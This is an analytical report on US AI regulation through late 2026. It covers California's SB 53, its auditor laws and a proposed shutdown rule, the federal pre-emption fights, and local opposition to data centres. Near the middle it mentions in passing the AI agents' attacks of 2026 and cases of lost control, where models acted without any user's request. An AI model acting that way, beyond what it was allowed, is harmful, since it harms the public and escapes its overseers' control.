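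Wiener built SB 53 largely around the first three of these. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the bill's sponsors, and the first two had also backed SB 1047. An earlier draft required outside audits, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 a stricter version of the new law. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the enacted text.

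| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost, and some expensive fine-tuned versions | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Harm addressed | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage from specified causes | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident |
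| Safety plan | Developer must write, publish and follow one | Large developer must write, publish and follow one |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No general ban, but developers must publish a report on each new model |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
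| Penalties | Up to 10% of training compute cost, 30% for repeat violations, where there is harm or imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on assessing or managing critical safety risks |
| Checks on customers of computing clusters | Required | Not required |

SB 53 kept the computing threshold that Newsom had criticised as a poor measure of danger. Its main advance on voluntary promises was to make it illegal for a large developer to ignore its own published plan, though the developer still wrote most of that plan itself. A $1 million fine would also matter much less to a developer with more than $500 million in revenue than the penalties in SB 1047 would have.

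SB 53, the softer bill, received 59 votes in the Assembly, 11 more than SB 1047. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists the Republicans Diane Dixon and Kate Sanchez among those in favour. One Senate committee had approved the bill by 13 votes to 0, with Republican support. But the final Senate vote was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), almost the same as the vote on SB 1047 a year earlier.

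Industry opinion moved further. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the final vote. Meta, which had fought SB 1047, called the new law a positive step. OpenAI had asked Newsom to let companies satisfy California's rules through agreements with federal or European authorities, but it did not campaign against SB 53 as openly as it had against SB 1047. The trade group Chamber of Progress still opposed state regulation of this kind. *Turning a Blind Eye* (2025), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called SB 53 "really-not-very-harmful" and in many ways good.

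### Why the second bill became law

The legislature passed both bills by wide margins, so the main question is why Newsom signed SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047. The most convincing explanation is that SB 53 was weaker. It left out the provisions that worried developers most, and several large companies then softened their opposition, so Newsom could sign it without choosing between safety advocates and the whole industry.

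A calmer debate is a weaker explanation for Newsom's signing of SB 53. The working group did give him expert support, and in the signing announcement Wiener thanked him for convening it (Governor of California, 2025). But the debate was not calm everywhere. *Turning a Blind Eye*, published a month after the signing, criticised "accelerationists", who favour rapid development, and "safetyists" for still judging policies by who supported them. Where the debate was calmer, it was probably because the bill contained less to fight over.

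The fight over SB 1047 helps explain why Newsom faced a second bill so soon. He vetoed SB 1047 but accepted that catastrophic risks deserved attention, which committed him to finding an alternative. Wiener could then draw on the experts' report for measures that Newsom could hardly dismiss as unscientific. SB 1047 may also have made SB 53's disclosure rules look moderate by comparison, although nobody can know how SB 53 would have fared without the earlier bill.

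National politics gave Newsom a further reason to act. Joe Biden was president when Newsom vetoed SB 1047. By June 2025, Republicans in Congress were trying to block state AI laws, and Newsom introduced the experts' report with an attack on President Trump's budget bill (Governor of California, 2025). The report and the law let him present California as an alternative to Trump. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, he described the law as a blueprint for other states. The timing fits this explanation, but it fits the others equally well. Partisan conflict with Washington may have encouraged SB 53 even though the conflict inside California was not mainly partisan.

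The campaign for SB 1047 failed, but it probably contributed to SB 53, a useful law for safety advocates who wanted developers to disclose their safety practices. SB 53 did much less for advocates who wanted the state to verify those practices or stop a dangerous release. Industry groups that wanted light rules got a better result from SB 53, but they had to accept that California would regulate frontier AI.

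### SB 813, AB 1405 and the return of the shutdown rule

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two bills on the audits that SB 53 had left out. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a state designation, "independent verification organisation", for auditors with proven expertise in AI risks. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, sets up a register of AI auditors. From 2029, unregistered people may not sell or conduct audits needed to comply with state AI law, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405*.

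California's new AI laws regulate auditors but let developers decide whether to use them. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) expressly states that it does not require any developer to hire an auditor or undergo an audit, so the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is wrong about audits. The article quotes Bauer-Kahan as saying that society could not expect the industry to "grade its own homework", but the new laws still allow developers to do that.

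SB 813 originally offered developers much more legal protection. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a version that gave them civil immunity for harm caused by models certified by a private body. A later draft, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), replaced immunity with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to disprove. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not settle it. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* suggests that courts may count an audit in a developer's favour, but notes that the meaning is unclear.

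The Senate approved the final version of SB 813 by 37 votes to 0, and the Assembly by 67 to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). The bill did not require audits or give developers a legal shield, so it posed little threat to developers or victims. The near-unanimity resembles the agreement on weak rules that Jacobson and colleagues found in earlier state laws. However, a system of qualified auditors would make a later audit requirement easier to enforce.

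Newsom sought stronger rules within days, after the AI agents' attacks alarmed the public. On 18 September he signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which brought forward deadlines under both new laws. It also called for officials and outside experts to recommend further changes, including an emergency shutdown requirement, popularly called a "kill switch". The order did not itself impose this requirement on any company. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) connects the idea to the shutdown clause in the bill Newsom had vetoed.

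Newsom also asked how to make companies report more cases of lost control, including attacks like those of 2026. SB 1047 would have required developers to report safety incidents within three days, including cases where a model autonomously did something no user had requested and this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Some of the 2026 attacks might have met that test.

The recommendations, released in November, go beyond SB 1047 in some respects. SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut a model down but largely left the decision to them. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes proposals that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, limit the use of AI systems to design their successors, and make independent testing compulsory. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI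 kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* says the report also proposed that officials might assign auditors to companies. SB 813, by contrast, lets a company pay its auditor, provided the fee does not depend on the result. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers.

These were still proposals when Newsom published them, and legislators could not introduce new bills until 7 December. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, will almost certainly decide whether to sign any resulting bills.

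## The fight over blocking state AI laws

California can enforce SB 53 only as long as Congress does not block state AI laws. In 2025, months before Newsom signed the bill, Republican leaders in Congress tried to block such laws with a ten-year moratorium. After the Senate rejected it, they and the White House looked for other ways to block them, but none had produced a statute by December 2026.

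### From the House bill to the 99-1 vote

The moratorium began as a section of about 450 words in President Trump's tax and spending bill, by PolitiFact's count. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* describes a ban on state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems or automated decision systems, except laws that imposed criminal penalties. Automated decision systems include software that screens job applicants or prices insurance, so the section threatened older laws such as Colorado's insurance law as well as new rules for frontier AI. Laws that treated AI like any other technology, such as general privacy laws, would probably have survived, according to Kelley Drye's *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort to Block State AI*.

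The House passed the whole bill on 22 May 2025 by 215 votes to 214. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for it. She later wrote on X that she had not known about the AI section and would have voted no if she had, the Washington Examiner reported. A no vote from her would have defeated the bill. The party-line vote is poor evidence of what House Republicans thought about AI, because they were also voting on taxes, welfare and the border.

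In the Senate, supporters had to satisfy the Byrd Rule, which keeps provisions mainly unrelated to the budget out of bills that need only a simple majority. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, replaced the outright ban with a requirement that states observe the moratorium if they wanted new money from a federal broadband programme. The redraft called the moratorium a "temporary pause". Axios (2025) reported that the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, accepted this version because parts of it now had a small effect on the budget.

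Senators disagreed about how much money a state would risk by keeping its AI laws. Cruz said the condition applied only to a new fund of $500 million. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued in the Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old Cruz Budget Reconciliation* (2025) that the text put the programme's full $42 billion at risk. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, read it the same way. A state might give up a share of $500 million to keep its AI laws, but could hardly give up a share of $42 billion. The Senate removed the text before any official had to apply it, so nobody settled the question.

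Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, objected to the redraft partly because of her state's Elvis Act, which bars people from using AI to mimic a musician's voice without consent. She and Cruz agreed to shorten the pause to five years and to exempt some laws protecting children and artists. But critics noticed that a law could still lose its exemption if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*. A company could have used that phrase to challenge almost any child-safety law in court.

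Blackburn abandoned the deal on 30 June. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* quotes her saying "we can't block states" until Congress has passed its own laws on children's safety and online privacy. That evening she joined Cantwell, the Republican Susan Collins and the Democrat Ed Markey in proposing to remove the whole provision, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). The Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 after 4 a.m. on 1 July. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* names Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, as the only senator who voted to keep it.

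The 99 votes to remove the provision exaggerate the opposition to it. Cruz himself voted to remove it after the deal failed, but maintained that it would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) attributes the defeat to a handful of Republican dissenters, who were enough because Republicans had a slim majority and Democrats were united. Many of the 99 would probably have accepted some form of moratorium. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised to keep trying to pass one.

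### Who opposed the moratorium

State officials objected to losing powers they already used. Forty state attorneys general opposed the moratorium, and Cantwell warned that it would leave people exposed to AI-assisted fraud. In a letter (2025), 17 Republican governors led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, formerly Trump's press secretary, praised the rest of Trump's bill but warned that the moratorium would "undo all the work states have done" against the misuse of AI. Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* (2025) points out that many Republican-run states had AI laws of their own to defend. State and local government bodies sent a separate protest, published by NASCIO (2025), the association of state chief information officers.

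Other opponents worried about particular harms. Parents whose children had died after being harmed online asked senators to remove the moratorium. Accounting Today's *Senate strikes AI provision from tax bill* reports that Nashville's music industry wanted to protect the Elvis Act. The Center for American Progress feared that states would no longer be able to stop companies from using AI to fire workers or refuse health insurance claims. The AFL-CIO, a union federation, also opposed the moratorium.

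Populists on the right distrusted both Washington and the technology companies. Greene called the moratorium a violation of states' rights and said nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, also spoke against it. AI safety advocates called it a gift to an industry that wanted to avoid accountability for its products. The safety groups in the coalition included Encode, a sponsor of SB 53, and Americans for Responsible Innovation. Anthropic published an opinion article against the moratorium. The investor Marc Andreessen argued for it, and his firm later helped fund Leading the Future's super PACs, which supported pre-emption.

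Few of these objections concerned frontier AI, apart from Greene's second point and the safety groups' complaint. But the moratorium would have covered SB 53, so safety advocates benefited from a campaign that others fought mainly over deepfakes, children and states' powers. The campaign's main claim, that states would lose existing protections, was accurate. Cruz's explanation of his defeat was less accurate, since he blamed China, Newsom and "radical left-wing groups", among others, but left out the Republican officials who had opposed him.

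### Why the coalition could block a law but not write one

These groups could defeat the moratorium together because they only had to oppose it, without deciding which state laws the whole country needed. State laws stayed in force if Congress did nothing, so Tennessee could keep the Elvis Act and California could go on drafting rules for frontier models.

A federal law would force the coalition to make that decision, and its members wanted different things. Phil Weiser, the Democratic attorney general of Colorado, opposed the moratorium but accepted that Congress could override state rules with a "robust and protective" law that state attorneys general could enforce (*Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress*). Letitia James, his counterpart in New York, thought every state should be free to make its own rules (Insurance Journal, *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not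 to Block AI Laws*, 2025). Blackburn wanted federal laws for children and privacy first. A safety group might give up all of this in exchange for strict duties on frontier developers, but those duties would not help musicians or fired workers.

A coalition formed to block a measure can break up if the measure's supporters satisfy enough of its members separately. Cruz tried this with Blackburn and, by his account, nearly succeeded. He could not offer many more exemptions, because a moratorium that exempted every law somebody cared about would have blocked very little.

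A simpler explanation for the lack of a federal AI law is that Congress has struggled to regulate technology in general. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, complained in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* that the country had no federal privacy or social media law either. Disagreement within one coalition cannot explain all of those failures, though similar disagreements may have contributed.

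### The defence bill, the executive order and the framework

In November 2025, House Republican leaders tried to put a ban on state AI laws into the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The White House campaigned aggressively for the clause, and the Republican governors Sanders, Spencer Cox of Utah and Ron DeSantis of Florida objected (Justin, *Republican Governors Criticize Trump Push to Ban State AI Rules*). Thirty-six attorneys general signed a letter against it (National Association of Attorneys General, *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*, 2025). They warned about scams, "delusional" chatbot answers and AI tools that behaved inappropriately with children (JURIST, *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation*, 2025). Congress still had no federal safety duties to offer in exchange for the states' powers, so the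 old coalition could reassemble without settling its differences. Republicans dropped the clause in December.

Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order required the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and it denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. The order could not cancel a state law by itself, and it placed no safety duties on developers. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, argued that a president has no authority to ban state AI regulation.

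States still had reason to fear the administration. In 2026 Colorado replaced its broad AI Act of 2024 with one that mainly requires notices, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Musk's company xAI. EPIC complained that the new law removed important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have hastened the change but were probably not its only cause, because Weiser had already criticised the earlier law's burdens.

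The White House also opposed a Republican safety bill in Utah. Like SB 53, Representative Doug Fiefia's HB 286 called for published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection. A House committee approved it without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the administration then told the state Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in that chamber. In June, Fiefia won a Republican primary against a sitting state senator with 69.5 per cent of the vote. Voters may have had other reasons to choose him, but his dispute with the White House did not prevent his nomination. Republicans in Washington often disagreed with Republicans in the states over pre-emption.

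On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" to replace state laws. EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion". Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, supported some federal pre-emption but told Raw Story that senators had not agreed how much. In July the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, sought comments on its theory that federal rules already override state laws like Colorado's AI Act wherever they conflict. EPIC replied that the commission had no power to pre-empt state law.

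### The Obernolte-Trahan bill and Illinois SB 315

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan were the first to offer substantial safety duties in return for pre-emption. They released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft, on 4 June 2026. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), the bill would have turned the main state laws on frontier AI into national standards, which state attorneys general could help enforce. It would also have raised the annual budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models, from $15 million to $100 million.

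The draft would have absorbed SB 315, a frontier safety bill that Illinois had just passed when the draft appeared, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Trahan's office groups SB 315 with SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as a source of standards for transparency, audits and whistleblower protection. Illinois legislators passed the bill despite the executive order, and it gave Congress another state standard to match.

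The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A letter from 203 state lawmakers in 42 states predicted that companies would use the pre-emption clause to challenge other state laws in court. By contrast, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as sceptical of any strict requirements on companies.

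In July the sponsors introduced the frontier provisions separately as the FRONTIER Act, with a narrower pre-emption clause. Trahan announced further changes on 19 November.

| | June draft | July bill | Trahan's November revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws overridden | Laws specifically regulating model development, for three years | New duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports | Only laws that protect the public less than the federal law |
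| State laws kept | Rules on how people use AI; product liability, civil-rights and privacy laws | General laws; rules for users of AI; protection of minors; state purchasing rules | Stricter state laws as well |
| Plans and incident reports | Required of large frontier developers | Required of large frontier developers, with some reporting duties for all frontier developers | Wider incident reporting |
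| Outside checks | Audits, and a licensed private verifier for each large developer | Yearly audits for large developers, and a verifier only for very large ones | New audit and disclosure duties where AI systems help build new models |

The July bill would have gone well beyond SB 53. *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) describes fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, and a power for the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order could last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after finding again that the risk existed. Developers could challenge an order at a hearing and in court. Safety advocates who cared mainly about frontier models would have gained a good deal from this exchange, but California would probably have lost the power to require independent testing, a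 requirement Newsom's advisers proposed in November.

The bill had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, which shows that a small cross-party group could agree on a text. Keeping a wider coalition together was harder. The June limits on state laws angered many Democrats and state legislators. Trahan's revision responded with what she called "floor preemption", under which federal law sets a minimum and states may go further. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by 1 December. This fits the view that people who can unite to block a law divide when they try to write one. The evidence is not conclusive, since the bill was only four months old and the White House's doubts may have slowed it anyway.

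### One national standard or fifty

The case for pre-emption rests on the cost of obeying many different laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) also reports the group's estimate that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA's chief economist expects from faster adoption of AI. His figure depends on CCIA's assumptions about adoption and productivity, so it is weak evidence of what state laws cost.

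Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, gave a more convincing example at a debate described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Some online-safety laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they would need to do so. A company cannot solve that problem by following the strictest state's rules everywhere. Schruers added that small businesses suffer most from inconsistent laws and may withdraw from some states.

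Frontier safety laws are a poor example of this problem. They apply to a few wealthy developers, and Trahan's office describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as closely related. The FRONTIER Act would leave most rules on the use of AI in place, including those protecting minors, so it would do little for a small company facing conflicting age-check requirements. The June draft would have helped small developers more directly by overriding a California law that requires even start-ups to publish summaries of their training data.

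A better reason for federal frontier rules is that a catastrophe would cross state borders. Fiefia, who opposes broad pre-emption, said in the same debate that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. A federal agency could also test models for the whole country, so that each state would not need its own experts.

Supporters of state authority answer that Congress has had years to act. By spring 2026, 38 states had passed AI legislation, by Raw Story's count, while Congress had no general AI law. Waiting for Congress would also have meant leaving AI less regulated than most Americans wanted. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, cites an Annenberg survey in which 65 per cent of Americans, including 53 per cent of Republicans, thought government had done too little to regulate AI, though the result does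 not show which level of government they wanted to act.

States can also try rules that Congress may later copy. Fiefia called states "laboratories of democracy", and the best evidence for this is the Obernolte-Trahan draft, which borrowed openly from three state laws. Colorado's revision shows that a state can change a law it finds too burdensome, though EPIC thought the revision made the law worse. Neither example shows that a state law has made frontier AI safer, and the three laws were too new for anyone to have measured their results when the draft borrowed from them.

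The length of a pause also matters to this argument. Fiefia told other Republican legislators in 2025 that a decade was "a lifetime in technology", as Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium* reports. By December 2026 he had the same complaint about a three-year pause. A pause gives Congress time to learn from existing laws, but it stops states from responding to new risks in the meantime.

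### Pre-emption after the 2026 election

In early December 2026, no federal statute pre-empted state AI laws as a class. The executive order remained the administration's main instrument, and it was still unclear whether its task force or the Federal Trade Commission's theory would succeed in court. The FRONTIER Act had gone to two House committees in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action. If Congress did not pass the bill before new members took their seats in January, a member would have to reintroduce it.

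The election shifted negotiations towards stronger state laws. Lau and colleagues put the new Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Trahan may now advance her revision without Obernolte. Amy Klobuchar, Cruz and John Thune had held separate talks in the Senate. Democrats also took full control of six more state governments, which may now pass AI laws faster than Congress can replace those laws.

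Neither side can get its way alone. Democrats would still need four Republican senators to end debate on an ordinary bill, and many more Republicans in both chambers to override a veto. Industry groups need Democratic votes to pass any pre-emption. Trahan's revision offers industry groups little, because developers would have to follow the new federal rules and could still face a stricter law in California.

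## Opposition to data centres

The fight over pre-emption involved mainly officials, lobbyists and campaign groups. Data centres drew in many more people, because residents could see the sites and argue about them at council meetings. In 2024 opposition was still mostly limited to individual towns. By November 2026 candidates from both parties were promising limits on construction, and voters in ten states were deciding local measures on data centres.

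### From zoning disputes to a campaign issue

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, counted $64 billion of projects that local opponents had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, then $98 billion in about three months, according to Mother Jones' *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025). Companies were also building many more data centres by then, which probably explains part of the increase. In November 2025, two Democrats in Georgia won seats on the commission that regulates the state's electric utility. One of them, Peter Hubbard, said voters cared most about affordability, with data centres "a very close second".

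Other campaigns began over pollution or the loss of countryside. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces much of the movement to Memphis, Tennessee, where Black-led groups challenged the pollution from an xAI site. Mother Jones' *Inside Ohio’s revolt against data centers* (2026) follows Nikki Gerber, who rents out canoes and campsites in southern Ohio. Amazon wanted to build a 1,300-megawatt data centre about 15 miles from her campground. (A large nuclear reactor produces roughly 1,000 megawatts.) Gerber and her allies collected signatures for a statewide ban on data centres above 25 megawatts. They needed 413,487 by July 2026, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, and the proposal did not qualify for that year's ballot.

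Opponents had more success in individual towns. In April 2026, residents of Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted 2,710 to 1,371 to give themselves a say over large tax-subsidy districts. Katzenberger (2026), in *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*, describes the vote as the first of its kind. Monterey Park, California, then voted 10,321 to 1,362 to ban data centres outright, according to the official county result reported in Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium in April, but the governor vetoed it, so New York's moratorium in July became the first to take effect in any state.

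Politicians did not divide neatly by party over data centres. Both candidates for governor of Ohio, the Democrat Amy Acton and the Republican Vivek Ramaswamy, proposed a moratorium, according to UA.News' *Ohio municipalities restrict data centers amid rising electricity costs*. President Trump signalled to Republicans that they should accept data centres, predicting that communities rejecting them would end up "backwards and poor", according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

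An August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults suggests why Republican candidates might ignore him. The researchers, whose article Talking Points Memo republished, found that 65 per cent opposed data centres in their own communities, including 76 per cent of Democrats, 67 per cent of independents and 52 per cent of Republicans. The 24-point gap between the parties is large, but about half of Republicans still disagreed with their president. The Republican figure is uncertain by several points because a sample of this size probably includes only about 300 Republicans.

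The researchers also asked people to explain their opposition in their own words. Twenty-eight per cent mentioned the environment, including one who said that draining local water reserves "would be catastrophic to our region". Another 15 per cent mentioned effects on their quality of life, such as noise or the look of the sites. Ten per cent mentioned utility costs, and one claimed that local water and electricity prices had "more than doubled" since a data centre arrived. Only 13 per cent expressed distrust of AI or the industry, including one who wanted AI "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment". Most of the others objected to the building and its effects on the area.

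### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

Senator Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez tried to connect these local complaints with the dangers of AI itself. When they announced their national moratorium on 25 March 2026, more than 100 communities already had their own, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026).

Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* defines an AI data centre as a site that develops or runs AI models at scale, or any site above 20 megawatts that has either liquid cooling or very power-hungry server racks. Companies would have to stop building and upgrading these sites until Congress expressly ended the moratorium and passed laws that met a long list of conditions. The laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before release and ensure that workers share in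 the gains from AI. They would also have to prevent new data centres from raising household bills, harming the environment or receiving subsidies, and give affected communities the right to reject them.

Approval before release would be a stronger safety rule than anything in SB 1047, which let developers judge their own models. But the moratorium bill ties this rule to an entire economic programme. Even if Congress required strict testing of frontier models, the moratorium would continue if legislators had not agreed how to share the industry's wealth. An advocate concerned only with frontier risk might be reluctant to accept this condition.

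Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine cosponsors, all Democrats. The March announcement had promised to protect "the future of humanity" from harmful products. The Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) instead mentions "long-term economic and social stability", perhaps because colleagues were more likely to support that goal. PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) noted on the day of the March announcement that the bill was unlikely to pass either chamber.

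### Abbott's reversal in Texas

Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had strongly supported the data-centre industry. He signed a 20-year sales-tax exemption for large data centres in 2015, and in November 2025 he called Texas the "epicenter of AI development". By June 2026, 56 per cent of Texas voters opposed data centres in their community and 29 per cent supported them, according to a poll cited in Fox 7 Austin's *Hinojosa urges Gov. Abbott to pause new data centers until lawmakers act*. Abbott then called for a ban on AI data centres in rural neighbourhoods and an end to the tax break. In July his Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, went further and called for a moratorium until the legislature passed new protections.

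On 3 August Texas governor Greg Abbott told regulators to stop connecting new data centres to the state's grid until they had audited the projects' power, water, finances and effects on neighbours. Large electricity users had asked to connect about 474 gigawatts of new demand, more than five times the state's record peak, with about 90 per cent of it for data centres. Many of these requests were probably speculative. Reason's *Greg Abbott Once Called Texas the 'Epicenter' of AI* (2026) notes that the grid operator had just adopted a process to screen out weak applications by requiring deposits and signed customers. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reports that Abbott's order paused the first study under that process.

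Critics in both parties thought the order was too weak. KERA News' *Texas governor's data center moratorium prompts calls for special legislative session* (2026) quotes the state's Republican agriculture commissioner, Sid Miller, calling it "all hat and no cattle". Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits in September, but an automated filing system kept approving some permits until campaigners noticed.

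Before the election, Hinojosa predicted that Abbott would lift the pause the day after it. She defeated him on 3 November, and ten days later his office allowed permits to resume, although the grid operator had not yet published its findings. *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026) reports that one of the first permits went to a gas-fired plant of about 750 megawatts for a SpaceX data centre.

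Data centres may have hurt Abbott, but his defeat is weak evidence that they decided the race. Republicans did badly across the country, and CBS News' *Data centers emerge as key issue in Texas politics* (2026) describes how, by autumn, both Abbott and Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate, were offering limits on data centres. In the August survey, opponents of data centres were more likely to favour Democrats even after the researchers allowed for party and ideology, but this does not establish which opinion came first. Reason reported after the election that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who did not.

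The pressure may still produce laws that outlast Abbott's pause. Twenty-three state senators, including the Republican chair of the finance committee, back a bill to repeal the tax exemption. Hinojosa, who takes office in January 2027, wants companies to prove that households will not pay more for power or water, and she wants to ban the companies' secrecy agreements. These proposals match Texans' complaints and would not affect how companies test or release AI models.

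### What voters decided in November

By Ballotpedia's count, voters decided 41 local measures about data centres on 3 November, and favoured restrictions or opposed development in 40 of them. Other published totals differ because they cover different periods, stages of counting or types of measure. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) gives Ballotpedia's total for the whole year. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* used the tracker Data Centers on the Ballot, and Fox 2 Detroit used figures from Rosebud Consulting. The advocacy group More Perfect Union published its own count in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues).

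| Count | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ballotpedia, election day | Local measures on 3 November | 40 of 41 against the industry |
| Ballotpedia, whole year | At least 50 measures on 2026 ballots | 46 of the 47 decided by 4 November favoured limits |
| Data Centers on the Ballot | 45 measures, as of the morning after | 33 restrictions passed, 6 more were ahead, 1 failed, 5 had no results |
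| Rosebud Consulting | Only the restrictions that voters approved | 44 |
| More Perfect Union | 47 measures, which it calls moratoriums | 44 passed |

Ballotpedia's figure is the best guide to the election day results, because National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* confirms that officials had counted the votes on all 41 measures. Forty results went against the industry, but not all of them were bans. In one community, for example, voters refused to open public land to data centres. The exception among the 41 was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings on large industrial projects but did not approve any project.

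The headline of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) exaggerated the results by claiming that all ten states had voted for bans. No state had held a statewide vote, and the article itself mentions at least six localities that chose outright bans. The most common approach was a cap on electricity demand, typically 25 megawatts. Other places adopted 180-day pauses or required voters to approve large projects. One Kansas measure places a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. The village of Perry, Ohio, voted to hold developers financially accountable for their promises about jobs and taxes, according to WVXU's *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers* (2026).

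The margins were nevertheless wide. Slade and colleagues report that 77 per cent of 265,967 votes supported limits, and early counts showed similar support for complete bans in the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard. These figures predate certification, which Ohio's election boards had to finish by 24 November. They also come from places where opposition was already strong, since more than half of the measures began with citizens' initiatives.

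### Checking the claims

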